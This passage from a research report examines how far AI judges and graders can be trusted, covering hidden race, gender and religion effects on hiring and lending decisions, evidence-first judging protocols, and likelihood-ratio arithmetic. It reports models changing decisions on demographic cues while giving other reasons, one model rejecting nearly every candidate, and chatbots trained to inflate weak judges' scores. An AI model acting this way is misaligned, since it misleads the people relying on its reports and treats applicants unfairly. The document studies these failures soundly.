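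When the models had to reason before deciding, the racial difference in the Meta test was no longer measurable. It returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. The researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. A strict limit probably leaves more candidates near the borderline, where a small bias can decide the outcome, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

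In the conditions where the bias appeared, neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found a justification that mentioned race or gender. The researchers also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés, and it did not acknowledge that signal in its reasoning for any of them. The judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested with labels were similarly silent, but here the models wrote their reasoning before the decision.

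Changing the activations of open models reduced bias more than instructions did. Karvonen and Marks identified the directions that separate races and genders and moved every activation to the midpoint along them. This kept the difference in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points in all their tests, including one where candidates' colleges were the only hint of race.

Those researchers chose race and gender in advance, so their method would have missed other factors. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such factors. A language model reads some applications and proposes features that might matter, then writes versions of each application with and without the feature. A feature counts as a hidden bias if it shifts decisions significantly and the model being tested cites it in its reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the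 decision changed.

In one loan application, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The finances were identical, but the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved those that mentioned a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions.

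This is probably the best example of reasoning that defends a verdict, since the model gave the same fact whatever weight would support its decision. But the religious cue may have affected how the model weighed the fact as it wrote, with no verdict settled beforehand. The study also had no condition without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning strengthened or weakened the bias.

Across seven models, the hidden effects on hiring ranged from about 3 to 5 points, smaller than the differences of up to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks found. In many other cases, the search discarded a feature because the model openly cited it. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, including ones that some jobs would justify, such as a preference for applicants with better Spanish.

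### Recording the evidence before scoring

If a judge chooses its arguments to suit its verdict, one remedy is to make it collect evidence before it can state a preference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on five small open judges: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B. The judges compared two summaries of a document under five conditions:

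- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Truth:** the first summary is labelled as the work of a language model, and the second as the work of a traditional program that extracts sentences.
- **Flip:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries have credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides under the flipped labels, then sees the original ones and may revise its verdict.

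In most experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, so one label was false even in the Truth condition. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties, so the right verdict was usually a tie, whatever the labels.

Each judge worked in three ways. It could give a verdict with a short explanation, or evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The remaining protocol, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

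1. For each summary and criterion, the judge writes a note that quotes or cites supporting passages. It may not give a verdict.
2. The notes are locked, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes.
3. The scores are added up to give the verdict, with a justification that refers to the notes.

The next table shows how often the judges preferred the first summary, averaged over the five judges' published counts.

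| Condition | Verdict with explanation | Evaluation by criteria | Evidence locked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 50.6% | 14.5% | 5.4% |
| Truth | 92.2% | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Flip | 86.2% | 78.1% | 5.7% |
| Placebo | 75.8% | 57.7% | 5.9% |

Adding the labels in the Truth condition raised the preference for the first summary by about 42 points under the simple protocol and 64 points under the criteria, and the increase was larger with the criteria for every judge. Without labels, judges using the criteria called 76% of pairs ties, but most of those ties disappeared when the labels were added. Apparently the criteria gave judges more ways to justify a preference. Under the locked protocol, the labels changed almost nothing.

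Asking for criteria also made judges more sensitive to style. When the researchers padded one summary or gave it a more confident tone, it gained 8 to 14 points with criteria, 4 to 11 with the simple protocol, and at most 2 with locked evidence.

In the Reveal-After condition, judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts under the simple protocol, 76 to 82% with criteria, and 5 to 22% with locked evidence. Some of these changes may come from a general tendency to revise an answer when a prompt supplies new information.

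The results have several weaknesses as evidence about reasoning. When the labels were swapped, a judge that followed them should have switched to the second summary, but the preference for the first hardly changed. The paper describes this as negligible anchoring to the labels in one place and strong anchoring in another. The counts show that adding labels changed verdicts, but not that judges followed the labels. When the two summaries were identical, judges called at least 97.6% of pairs ties despite the labels, so the effect seems to need some difference in wording.

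The criteria condition may not have tested reasoning before a verdict. According to the paper, judges wrote notes and scores first, but under the published prompt, they give the verdict first and then explain it in two to four sentences. If the judges followed that format, the condition tested the effect of adding criteria to a fast verdict.

It is unclear whether the locked protocol succeeded by helping the judge ignore labels or by making it less likely to pick a winner. It produced ties in 82 to 94% of cases, and a judge that nearly always calls a tie will rarely be swayed by any cue. Ties were usually right for these pairs. When two summaries really differed, the judges picked the language model's over the extracted one almost every time, but the paper doesn't report which protocol they used for those comparisons. The labels also stayed visible while the judge wrote its notes, so they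 could have influenced which passages it quoted. A developer who controls the prompt can delete the labels, so the protocol would be most useful for cues such as tone, which nobody can delete without rewriting the answer.

### When does reasoning add an independent check?

Reasoning tests a first verdict only if it could lead to a different one. In a calculation, each written step limits the next, so a judge that initially favours the longer solution may still get a number that contradicts that solution. When comparing two stories, the judge can call the same sentence vivid or overwritten, and nothing in the text forces it to choose the description that goes against its initial preference.

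Wang and colleagues' results for false authority fit this account. The researchers gave judges multiple-choice questions and attached a made-up expert endorsement to a wrong option. The cue and format were the same in all four subjects. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Llama 3.3 | R1-70b (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
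| Mathematics | 27 | 3 | 12 | 19 |
| Chemistry | 31 | 13 | 20 | 2 |
| History | 18 | 17 | 17 | 32 |
| Psychology | 12 | 12 | 6 | 26 |

DeepSeek-R1 resisted the false expert much better than DeepSeek-V3 in mathematics and chemistry, where a judge can often work out the answer. It lost that advantage in history and psychology, which depend more on recall. R1-70b was less robust overall, but it too compared better with its related model in mathematics and chemistry than in history and psychology. A judge that doesn't remember a date can't work it out, so an expert's claim may be the best evidence in the prompt.

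Some questions about social life, like many in science, have answers that can be checked. In an ambiguous BBQ question about a bombing, a judge can check whether the text says who planted the bomb, which may be why reasoning models gave the right answer more often. Choosing whom to interview, however, requires weighing many qualities with no agreed formula, and reasoning helped only with some wordings of the prompt.

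Taken together, the studies suggest that reasoning mostly elaborates the first verdict in matters of taste, preference and social judgement. This is an inference from the small gains on ordinary chat, the hidden influences on hiring and lending, and the finding that models often settle such answers before they write. No study here gave one judge the same cue on both proofs and stories and tracked each verdict. Some results also don't fit a simple division between proofs and matters of taste. Reasoning reduced the harm from a false majority even on preferences, and false expert endorsements did little damage on the preference datasets. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, where models predicted uncertain outcomes from a few facts about a person, reasoning overturned most of the original differences but produced many more of its own.

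Reasoning doesn't always help on checkable tasks either. Phi-4 marked solutions slightly less accurately when it reasoned. Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may reason about preferences more carefully. But GPT-5.6-Sol's results on feasibility suggest that the difficulty with open-ended judgements remained in September 2026.

The type of task matters even more when developers use a judge's scores to train another model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), chatbots trained with ordinary judges earned steadily higher scores from those judges, while a stronger judge began to score them lower. Training with reasoning judges produced substantially different results. The tasks had answers that nobody can check directly, so no calculation or test result could contradict a judge's reasoning.

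## When does biased training undermine trust in a verdict?

When no calculation or test can check a verdict, whether to trust it depends largely on how the system learned to give it. The same is true of human experts. A veteran firefighter and a veteran stock picker may both act on a strong feeling they can't explain, but the firefighter's feeling is usually more reliable.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

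In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters' successes, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, so that the cues an expert can observe are reliably linked to what happens next. The expert must also have had a good chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but they can develop skill because the odds stay the same. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback, but prices follow few stable patterns for them to learn.

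Kahneman and Klein warned that people feel sure when the evidence seems to fit together, even if they never had a chance to learn what it means, so confidence is not one of the conditions for trusting a verdict.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from wicked ones, where it misleads. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century hospital physician who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease. Automated decisions can also distort their own feedback. A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan.

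In 2015, Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer described the contrast by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the two settings match and wicked if they don't. Computer scientists call such a mismatch distribution shift.

These conditions also apply to graders, except that feedback doesn't have to be quick, because training pairs each input with its label no matter how long the label took to obtain. But the weights usually stay fixed after training, so a deployed grader doesn't learn from its mistakes as a working firefighter does.

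### Three graders and their feedback

Suppose a developer trains a grader on solutions to mathematics problems, using labels from a program that checks each final answer. The environment is regular because arithmetic doesn't vary between textbooks, and the feedback is accurate but covers only final answers. A solution in which two errors cancel out gets a positive label, so the grader learns little about judging proofs. Even with accurate labels, it could still learn a shortcut, such as preferring longer solutions.

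Whether to trust a grader trained on human preferences depends on what its verdict is supposed to show. The labels accurately record what annotators chose, so the learning environment is kind for predicting such choices. The same labels can mislead a grader meant to find the more accurate answer, because annotators may reward a confident claim they cannot check. A developer could reasonably trust such a grader to predict which of two greetings users will like, but distrust its choice between two medical answers.

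Research proposals are harder to judge than either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience did the scoring, and four of them rated each proposal from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

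Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but it made confidence more informative. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% among judgements marked as strongly confident. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with the label in 77% of these fairly clear cases.

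The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. If the 92 pairs were independent, a judge that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so Fable 5's best score was barely above chance. The other models scored within that range. The actual uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so the pairs are not fully independent.

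Some of the models' errors look like shortcuts. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same research question, 42% of the models' justifications focused on how well they answered it, even though judges were instructed not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs. When Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of researchers' preferences, the models often just noted which techniques a particular researcher liked.

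It is unclear whether human experts meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions here. A research project can take months or years to prove its worth, and nobody finds out how the rejected proposal would have gone. In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements about behavior but few of those about value. The 77% therefore measures agreement among experts, which may be higher or lower than their accuracy.

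Models do better when the task itself supplies feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design experiments, see the results and plan further ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Both projects differ from TASTE in many ways besides feedback, so they support the feedback explanation but don't prove it.

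A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. If that is right, the results are better evidence about quick judgements than careful ones.

### Can a learned response track what matters morally?

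The philosopher Peter Railton is hopeful that moral verdicts don't fail the feedback condition altogether, even though no experiment can show whether an act was wrong. In a 2014 article, he described a lawyer with a gut feeling that a trial is going badly, although everything looks fine on the surface. Her years in court have made her sensitive to the jurors' faces and posture, and she turns out to be right.

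Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, extends the idea to machines. He uses human infants as a model for how a system could learn to detect ethically relevant features reliably and respond to them appropriately. Within weeks of birth, infants form expectations about speech sounds and show surprise when a sound violates them. By nine months, they can infer other people's goals from their actions. By three or four years old, they question an authority's rules if they think the rules are harmful or unfair. Railton explains much of this through general-purpose learning, in which a child predicts what will happen and adjusts when the prediction fails. Language models have learned grammar from text in a comparable way, without anyone programming in the rules, and he suggests that artificial systems might also learn ethically relevant patterns from human interaction. He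 doesn't think they would need human feelings to do so.

Other philosophers have also argued that moral intuitions come from rational learning. Shaun Nichols and colleagues use a principle from research on how children learn words. Suppose a child hears three examples of wrongdoing, and in each of them someone causes damage. A narrow rule forbids causing damage and covers 10 kinds of situation. A broad rule also forbids allowing damage and covers 40. If each example is a random draw from the situations that the true rule forbids, the evidence favours the narrow rule by

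(1/10)³ ÷ (1/40)³ = 4³ = 64 to 1.

The child has good reason to conclude that the rule is about causing damage, even though no one explained the distinction.

A critic can accept all of this psychology and still deny that it justifies relying on the intuition, because the calculation assumes that the examples are a fair sample. If adults only mention damage that someone caused, since failures to prevent it are less noticeable, the child reasons just as well, but the figure of 64 to 1 is meaningless. Similarly, a reward model can learn to prefer longer responses because its training worked correctly on an unrepresentative set of pairs.

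The comparison with language is also limited, because a community's usage determines what is grammatical but its disapproval doesn't determine what is wrong. A child who learns to speak as the community speaks has learned the language correctly, but a child in a prejudiced community could predict everyone's disapproval perfectly and still misjudge what is wrong.

Railton's case is strongest for detecting features such as harm, intention and broken promises. People often discover their mistakes about these, for instance when someone who seemed unhurt starts to cry. His case is weaker for judging how much each feature should count. Likewise, a grader may become good at recognising insults but learn how much an insult should lower the score entirely from its annotators.

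### The debunking argument

Debunking arguments cast doubt on a belief by pointing to its origin. In an example from Richard Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), you believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that causes this belief. The belief may be true, but you should stop relying on it until you have checked it, because the pill would have produced it no matter who won.

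For a grader, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training caused the grader to give this verdict.
2. It would have given the same verdict whether or not the verdict was right.
3. Someone who learns this, and has no independent evidence, is no longer justified in believing the verdict.

The discovery in the last step is a defeater. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, explains why it has this effect. If *v* is the verdict, then

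odds that v is right, after seeing it = odds before × P(v given | v right) / P(v given | v wrong).

When the grader is equally likely to give the verdict whether the verdict is right or wrong, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A fraction of 9 turns even odds into a 90% chance that the verdict is right.

The premise about what would have happened is hard to interpret for some truths. It makes little sense to ask what someone would have believed if 2 + 2 had not been 4, and basic moral truths, if there are any, may be similar. This difficulty mostly doesn't arise for graders, because an experimenter can change the input instead of imagining different arithmetic. For example, they can attach the same cue to a wrong solution and see whether the grader still accepts it.

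### Which biased datasets defeat a verdict?

Most biased datasets don't make a grader's verdicts worthless everywhere. The table applies the fraction to cases from earlier in the report.

| Bias in the training data | Value of the fraction |
|---|---|
| A digit always appears with the same vehicle, and the network relies only on the digit | 1, once digits and vehicles vary separately |
| The longer answer is better in 90% of pairs, and length outweighs content | 9 on similar pairs; 1 where longer answers are better half the time |
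| A stock phrase mostly marks the preferred answer | About 1 if only one answer has the phrase and the grader follows it; otherwise largely unaffected |
| Annotators slightly favour jargon | Close to 1 only when the answers are otherwise about equally good |

The digit case fully meets the debunking condition. The stock phrase and jargon cases meet it only for some inputs, and the verdicts on the rest are still useful evidence. A user who can see whether the phrase is present could discard the affected verdicts and keep the others.

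Length bias is the disputed case. The grader's verdicts are good evidence on pairs like those in its training data, yet it would have chosen the same answer even if that answer had been full of errors. A reliabilist can accept these verdicts as long as such pairs remain typical, but the verdicts fail the safety condition.

Random labelling errors do less harm than any of these biases. If annotators pick the wrong answer in 20% of pairs through inattention alone, the right answer still gets most of the labels, and a grader with enough data can learn the right rule. Errors do more harm when they correlate with a feature the grader can detect.

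A skew in the training data is not, by itself, enough reason to set a verdict aside. The image networks that Kirichenko and colleagues studied had learned to recognise birds even from photographs with misleading backgrounds, and some makers of reward models have overcorrected for length. Hearing about a skew gives a user reason to ask for a swap test. If the test shows that the verdict follows the cue regardless of content, the user has reason to set the verdict aside.

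### Human and algorithmic bias

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* (2020) that bias in programs and implicit bias in people can both emerge from ordinary learning about patterns, even if nobody intended it and no explicit stereotype is stored. Both also rely on what she calls proxy attributes, which seem harmless but correlate with a socially sensitive one. For example, Amazon's hiring tool inferred applicants' sex from the names of their colleges.

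Proxies make the bias hard to remove. Deleting the sensitive attribute changes little if its proxies remain, but deleting the proxies too may reduce accuracy. Johnson concludes that there is no purely algorithmic solution, because someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up and for what purpose.

Biased labels can also make some verdicts less trustworthy without affecting others. Suppose half the men and half the women who apply for a job are qualified, and a grader has learned to reproduce prejudiced managers' decisions.

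| Applicants | Qualified ones it accepts | Unqualified ones it accepts | Chance that an accepted applicant is qualified | Chance that a rejected applicant is qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Women | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

An acceptance is equally good evidence that an applicant is qualified for both men and women, but the rejection of a woman is weak evidence that she is unqualified. An employer that checked only the people it hired would find no difference between the groups.

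Johnson's comparison has a practical limit, because graders are easier to test for bias than human managers are. A tester can show a grader the same application a thousand times with different names, using a fresh copy each time so that earlier versions don't affect the verdict, whereas a human manager would notice the repetition by the second or third.

### Can a verdict be irrational because of its history?

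A debunking argument undermines a verdict when someone learns where the verdict came from. Susanna Siegel thinks a verdict's origin can weaken its support even before then. In *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), she describes Jill, who fears without good reason that Jack is angry with her. When Jill sees him, her fear makes his neutral face look angry, and she takes this as evidence that he is angry. Siegel argues that Jill's experience gives her less support for that belief than a normal experience would, even though she has no idea that fear shaped it.

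The traditional view is that an experience happens to a person, like a headache, and only what the person does with it can be rational or irrational. Jill seems to be doing what anyone would do in believing her eyes. Siegel can accept that Jill is blameless, because on Siegel's account how rational a state is doesn't depend on whether the person chose it or could have known better.

A classifier's verdict can be irrational in this sense only if the classifier reasons or has beliefs. Otherwise, its verdict can be badly founded only in the way a faulty instrument's reading is. Siegel's view still matters for users, because it separates whether they are to blame for trusting a verdict from whether the verdict is good evidence. A doctor who doesn't know that an X-ray model's training data is skewed may be blameless for trusting the model's verdict, but not knowing doesn't make the verdict better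 evidence.

A good objection to extending the argument to reward models is that Jill's fear was unreasonable from the start, whereas a reward model fits its data as well as it can. But Siegel argues that prejudices people absorb from their community can be ill-founded even when everyone they know shares them. If she is right, a sound learning procedure doesn't make up for bad training material. An externalist can reach the same conclusion about the grader more simply, by pointing to its error rate.

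### Checking a grader against its own bias

Jill's mistake is also self-reinforcing, because the angry look her fear produced seems to confirm the fear. Developers can make a similar mistake when they test a grader on labels that share its bias.

A test set might contain 1,000 pairs of answers, with the longer answer better in 600 and the shorter one better in 400. The annotators, who skim, label the 600 correctly but also choose the longer answer in 250 of the other 400. Two graders are then tested on this set.

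| Grader | Agreement with the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 85% | 60% |
| Always picks the better answer | 75% | 100% |

The test ranks them in the wrong order. More pairs labeled by the same annotators would only make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

TASTE can't entirely avoid this problem. Baig and colleagues score models by their agreement with researchers because no other answer key is currently available. All ten researchers came from two organisations, so they may share assumptions that make them agree with one another more without making them more accurate. The test's design may also put models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 both wrote and filtered the proposals, which could have removed the differences in quality that similar models are best at detecting.

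One alternative is a standard that doesn't depend on raters' opinions of the proposals. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* measures the value of a paper by how fast it gathers citations, V(t) = dC/dt, where C is the number of citations so far. This avoids the raters' biases but introduces others, since researchers may cite a paper because its topic is fashionable or its authors are famous.

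A developer can test whether a grader relies on a known cue, such as length or a label, without knowing which answer is better. A swap test compares the grader's verdicts with one another, so it can reveal this reliance even if every annotator has the same weakness. It can't show whether the grader is right once the cue is gone.

### Moral intuitions as data

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models and which it uses in training them, Anthropic writes that Claude should "take moral intuitions seriously as data points even when they resist systematic justification". In the surrounding passage, Anthropic asks for humility and calibrated uncertainty about ethics, and compares moral questions to open questions in science.

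Calling an intuition a data point allows that it can be wrong and that other evidence can outweigh it. Anthropic also warns that a series of plausible steps can lead Claude to a harmful conclusion, so an intuition against that conclusion can be a useful check on the reasoning. But data points differ in quality, and the sentence doesn't specify how much each should count, which Kahneman and Klein's conditions offer a way to decide.

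Hogarth advised trusting an intuition when past experience is representative of the case and comes with plenty of valid feedback. By that standard, intuitions about familiar situations deserve more weight than intuitions about strange ones. *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, a set of lecture slides, applies this advice to a philosopher's example in which Mary can stop a runaway boxcar from killing five people by dropping one person through a trapdoor into its path. Probably nobody has that kind of experience with trapdoors and boxcars. The slides add that fast judgements are limited in other areas too. Even adults tend to be better at predicting how an object leaves a straight tube than a curved one. The slides suggest that moral intuitions may be dependable about sharing food in a small group but not about climate change.

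*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* criticises Anthropic's approach on similar grounds. It argues that common intuitions go badly wrong on questions where scale, economics or long-term effects matter. An AI system that advises very large numbers of people will face many such questions.

In *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) propose filtering moral intuitions before using them. They define a moral intuition as a confident, automatic judgement, such as that torturing a cat for fun is wrong. They would collect intuitions in controlled experiments designed to reduce bias, then ask people to justify them to one another. Justification may expose prejudice, but it could also eliminate intuitions that are sound but hard to defend, which Anthropic wants to keep. Confidence alone is also a poor filter. In TASTE, strongly confident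 researchers agreed with others little more than less confident researchers did until they had discussed the proposals.

Some philosophers would reject the demand for feedback. Someone who finds it obvious that a contradiction can't be true isn't making a prediction, and it would be odd to ask how often they had been right in worlds with different logic. A moral intuition might likewise express a basic commitment rather than a prediction. This argument may exempt some very general principles from the demand, but it doesn't fit with calling intuitions data points, which implies that they are evidence and can be better or worse evidence.

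The constitution doesn't specify whose intuitions it means. If Claude has moral intuitions of its own, they come from human writing and from later training, which the constitution helped to shape. So if Claude found the constitution's values intuitively right, that would be very weak evidence that they are right, just as a grader's agreement with the labels it learned from is very weak evidence that those labels are correct. Claude's intuitions could still be useful evidence about what people think, or about a feature of a case that an argument has overlooked.

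Anthropic accepts that training may have given its models mistaken beliefs or flawed values without the models being aware of it, and gives this as a reason for humans to keep the ability to correct them. It also holds that people's trust in AI should depend on whether the AI is reliable. Human overseers can check Claude's intuitions independently, though this check is weakest for biases they share with Claude.

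## How much weight should a fast verdict carry?

The weight a verdict deserves is the fraction by which Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds. Statisticians call this fraction the likelihood ratio. If a grader prefers answer A to answer B, it is

LR = P(grader picks A | A is better) / P(grader picks A | B is better).

### Two verdicts from one judge

Suppose a judge comparing two answers, A and B, gives a fast verdict, then reasons at length and gives another. Before either verdict, A and B are equally likely to be better, so the odds are 1 to 1. The fast verdict is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is better. Its likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so if it favours A, the odds that A is better become 9 to 1.

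The reasoned verdict is right 80% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If its errors are independent of the fast verdict's and it also favours A, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 36 to 1, or 97%. If the reasoning repeats the fast verdict, it favours A regardless of which answer is better, so its ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

Now suppose the reasoning repeats the fast verdict in 70% of cases and judges independently in the rest. After a fast verdict for A, the probability that the reasoned verdict is also A is

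- 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 if A is better;
- 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 if B is better.

The ratio is 0.94/0.76 = 1.24, and the odds rise only to about 11 to 1, or 92%.

Disagreement, unlike agreement, is as strong evidence as it would be from a fully independent check. The reasoned verdict can favour B only in the 30% of cases where the judge thinks independently, so the probability that it favours B is 0.06 if A is better and 0.24 if B is. The ratio is 1/4, the same as for an independent check.

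| Reasoned verdict | Odds for A if both favour A | Odds for A if the reasoning favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 to 1 (97%) | 2.25 to 1 (69%) |
| Repeats the fast verdict in 70% of cases | 11 to 1 (92%) | 2.25 to 1 (69%) |
| Always repeats it | 9 to 1 (90%) | Never happens |

When a judge mostly repeats its fast verdict, its agreement is weak evidence, but a change of mind is as strong evidence as it would be from an independent judge. Such changes are rare, though. If B is better, this judge corrects a wrong fast verdict 24% of the time, compared with 80% for an independent judge.

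The starting odds matter too. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a search for software flaws in which only 5% of the candidates are real. A scorer flags 90% of the real flaws and 30% of the false ones, and a judge then passes 85% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. If their errors are independent, a real flaw is 25.5 times (3 × 8.5) as likely as a false one to pass both stages, yet only 57% of the findings that pass both are real.

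### How independent are real judges?

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports results that allow a direct calculation. It compares GPT-6, which reasoned briefly before each verdict, with Jev, a commercial typed decision model. The results below are for 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

| | GPT-6 right | GPT-6 wrong |
|---|---|---|
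| **Jev right** | 266 | 9 |
| **Jev wrong** | 60 | 15 |

GPT-6 agreed with Jev in 97% of the cases where Jev was right and 20% of those where Jev was wrong, so agreement was 4.8 times as likely when Jev was right. If GPT-6's errors had been independent of Jev's, its overall accuracy of 93.1% would have made agreement 13.6 times as likely. Its agreement was therefore useful evidence that Jev was right, but much weaker evidence than its accuracy alone suggests.

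The overlap can be far greater when judges score answers against a rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive language-model judges on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. In the terms of the example above, it is as if the language models copied Jev on about 92% of these items. For another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, equivalent to copying about 74% of the time.

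Some of these shared errors may come from faulty labels. On most of the rating scales, the label was a rounded average of several people's ratings, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels. Still, the contrast with JudgeBench fits the evidence that reasoning adds an independent check mainly where a written step can contradict the first impression.

### Accuracy where the cue misleads

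A single accuracy figure can give the wrong weight to almost every verdict if the grader relies on a cue. Let *a* be its accuracy when the answer with the cue is better, and *c* its accuracy when the answer without the cue is better. A user can see which answer has the cue and which one the grader picked, so there are two ratios:

- a / (1 − c) if the grader picks the answer with the cue;
- c / (1 − a) if it picks the answer without the cue.

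A grader that always follows the cue, like the reward model in the length example, has *a* = 1 and *c* = 0. Its verdict has a ratio of 1 because it adds nothing to what a user could learn from the cue. If the cue no longer indicates quality and reasoning repeats the verdict in 70% of cases, agreement between the two verdicts brings the odds to only 1.24 to 1, or 55%.

Real graders usually fall between these extremes. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model on about 7,000 human preferences and tested it on RM-Bench, which pairs right and wrong answers written in different styles. The model was right in 87.2% of pairs when the better answer was more elaborate, but in only 44.9% when the worse answer was. The ratio is therefore 1.6 when it picks the elaborate answer and 3.5 when it picks the plain one, whereas its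 overall accuracy of 68.0% would suggest about 2.1 for every verdict. Starting from even odds, those verdicts justify confidence of 61% and 78%. A verdict that goes against the grader's known bias deserves more weight than one that matches it.

This reward model's overall accuracy also depends on how often the elaborate answer is better. It would be about 79% if the elaborate answer were better in 80% of pairs, and about 53% if it were better in 20%.

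This causes trouble when developers use a judge to compare chatbots. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of answers, measuring how often the judge accepts right and wrong ones, and correcting the judge's raw scores accordingly. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time gets a raw score of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%, and the correction recovers the true figure:

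(0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 60%.

Now suppose a rival chatbot is right only 50% of the time but writes so smoothly that the judge accepts half of its wrong answers. Its raw score is 70%, and the same correction lowers this to 67%, so the worse chatbot ranks higher. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in real data and warns that it can come with high apparent confidence. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each chatbot avoids the problem but requires more human labels.

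### Classifiers that abstain

One way to give each verdict its own weight is to compare the input with the training data. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, proposed an early version, which they called an epistemic classifier. It takes an ordinary network's verdict and looks for training examples whose activations lie within a set distance of the new input's, in one or more layers. It then adds one of three labels:

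- "I know" if all the nearby examples have the label that the network predicted;
- "I may know" if some have that label and others don't;
- "I don't know" if none has it, or if a layer has no nearby examples at all.

If the distance is tiny, the classifier always outputs "I don't know", and if it is huge, every class is nearby and the output is always "I may know". Virani and colleagues chose the distance that produced "I know" most often on validation data. Their argument that good average accuracy can't justify relying on an individual prediction resembles Buijsman's proposal to measure reliability only over similar inputs.

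The method can detect unfamiliar inputs and conflicting examples, but not a bias that runs through all the examples. For instance, the network trained on images that always paired a handwritten 0 with a car barely represents the vehicle in its activations. If it were given a 0 paired with a truck, the nearest examples in its later layers would all be zeros with cars, and the classifier would probably report high confidence.

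Xu, Lu and colleagues built a related idea into their reward model, which gives each pair of answers an uncertainty score that rises as the pair's activations move away from the training data. They kept this score separate from how evenly matched the two looked. More training data or a better judge can help with an unfamiliar pair, but probably not with a pair on which people disagree.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

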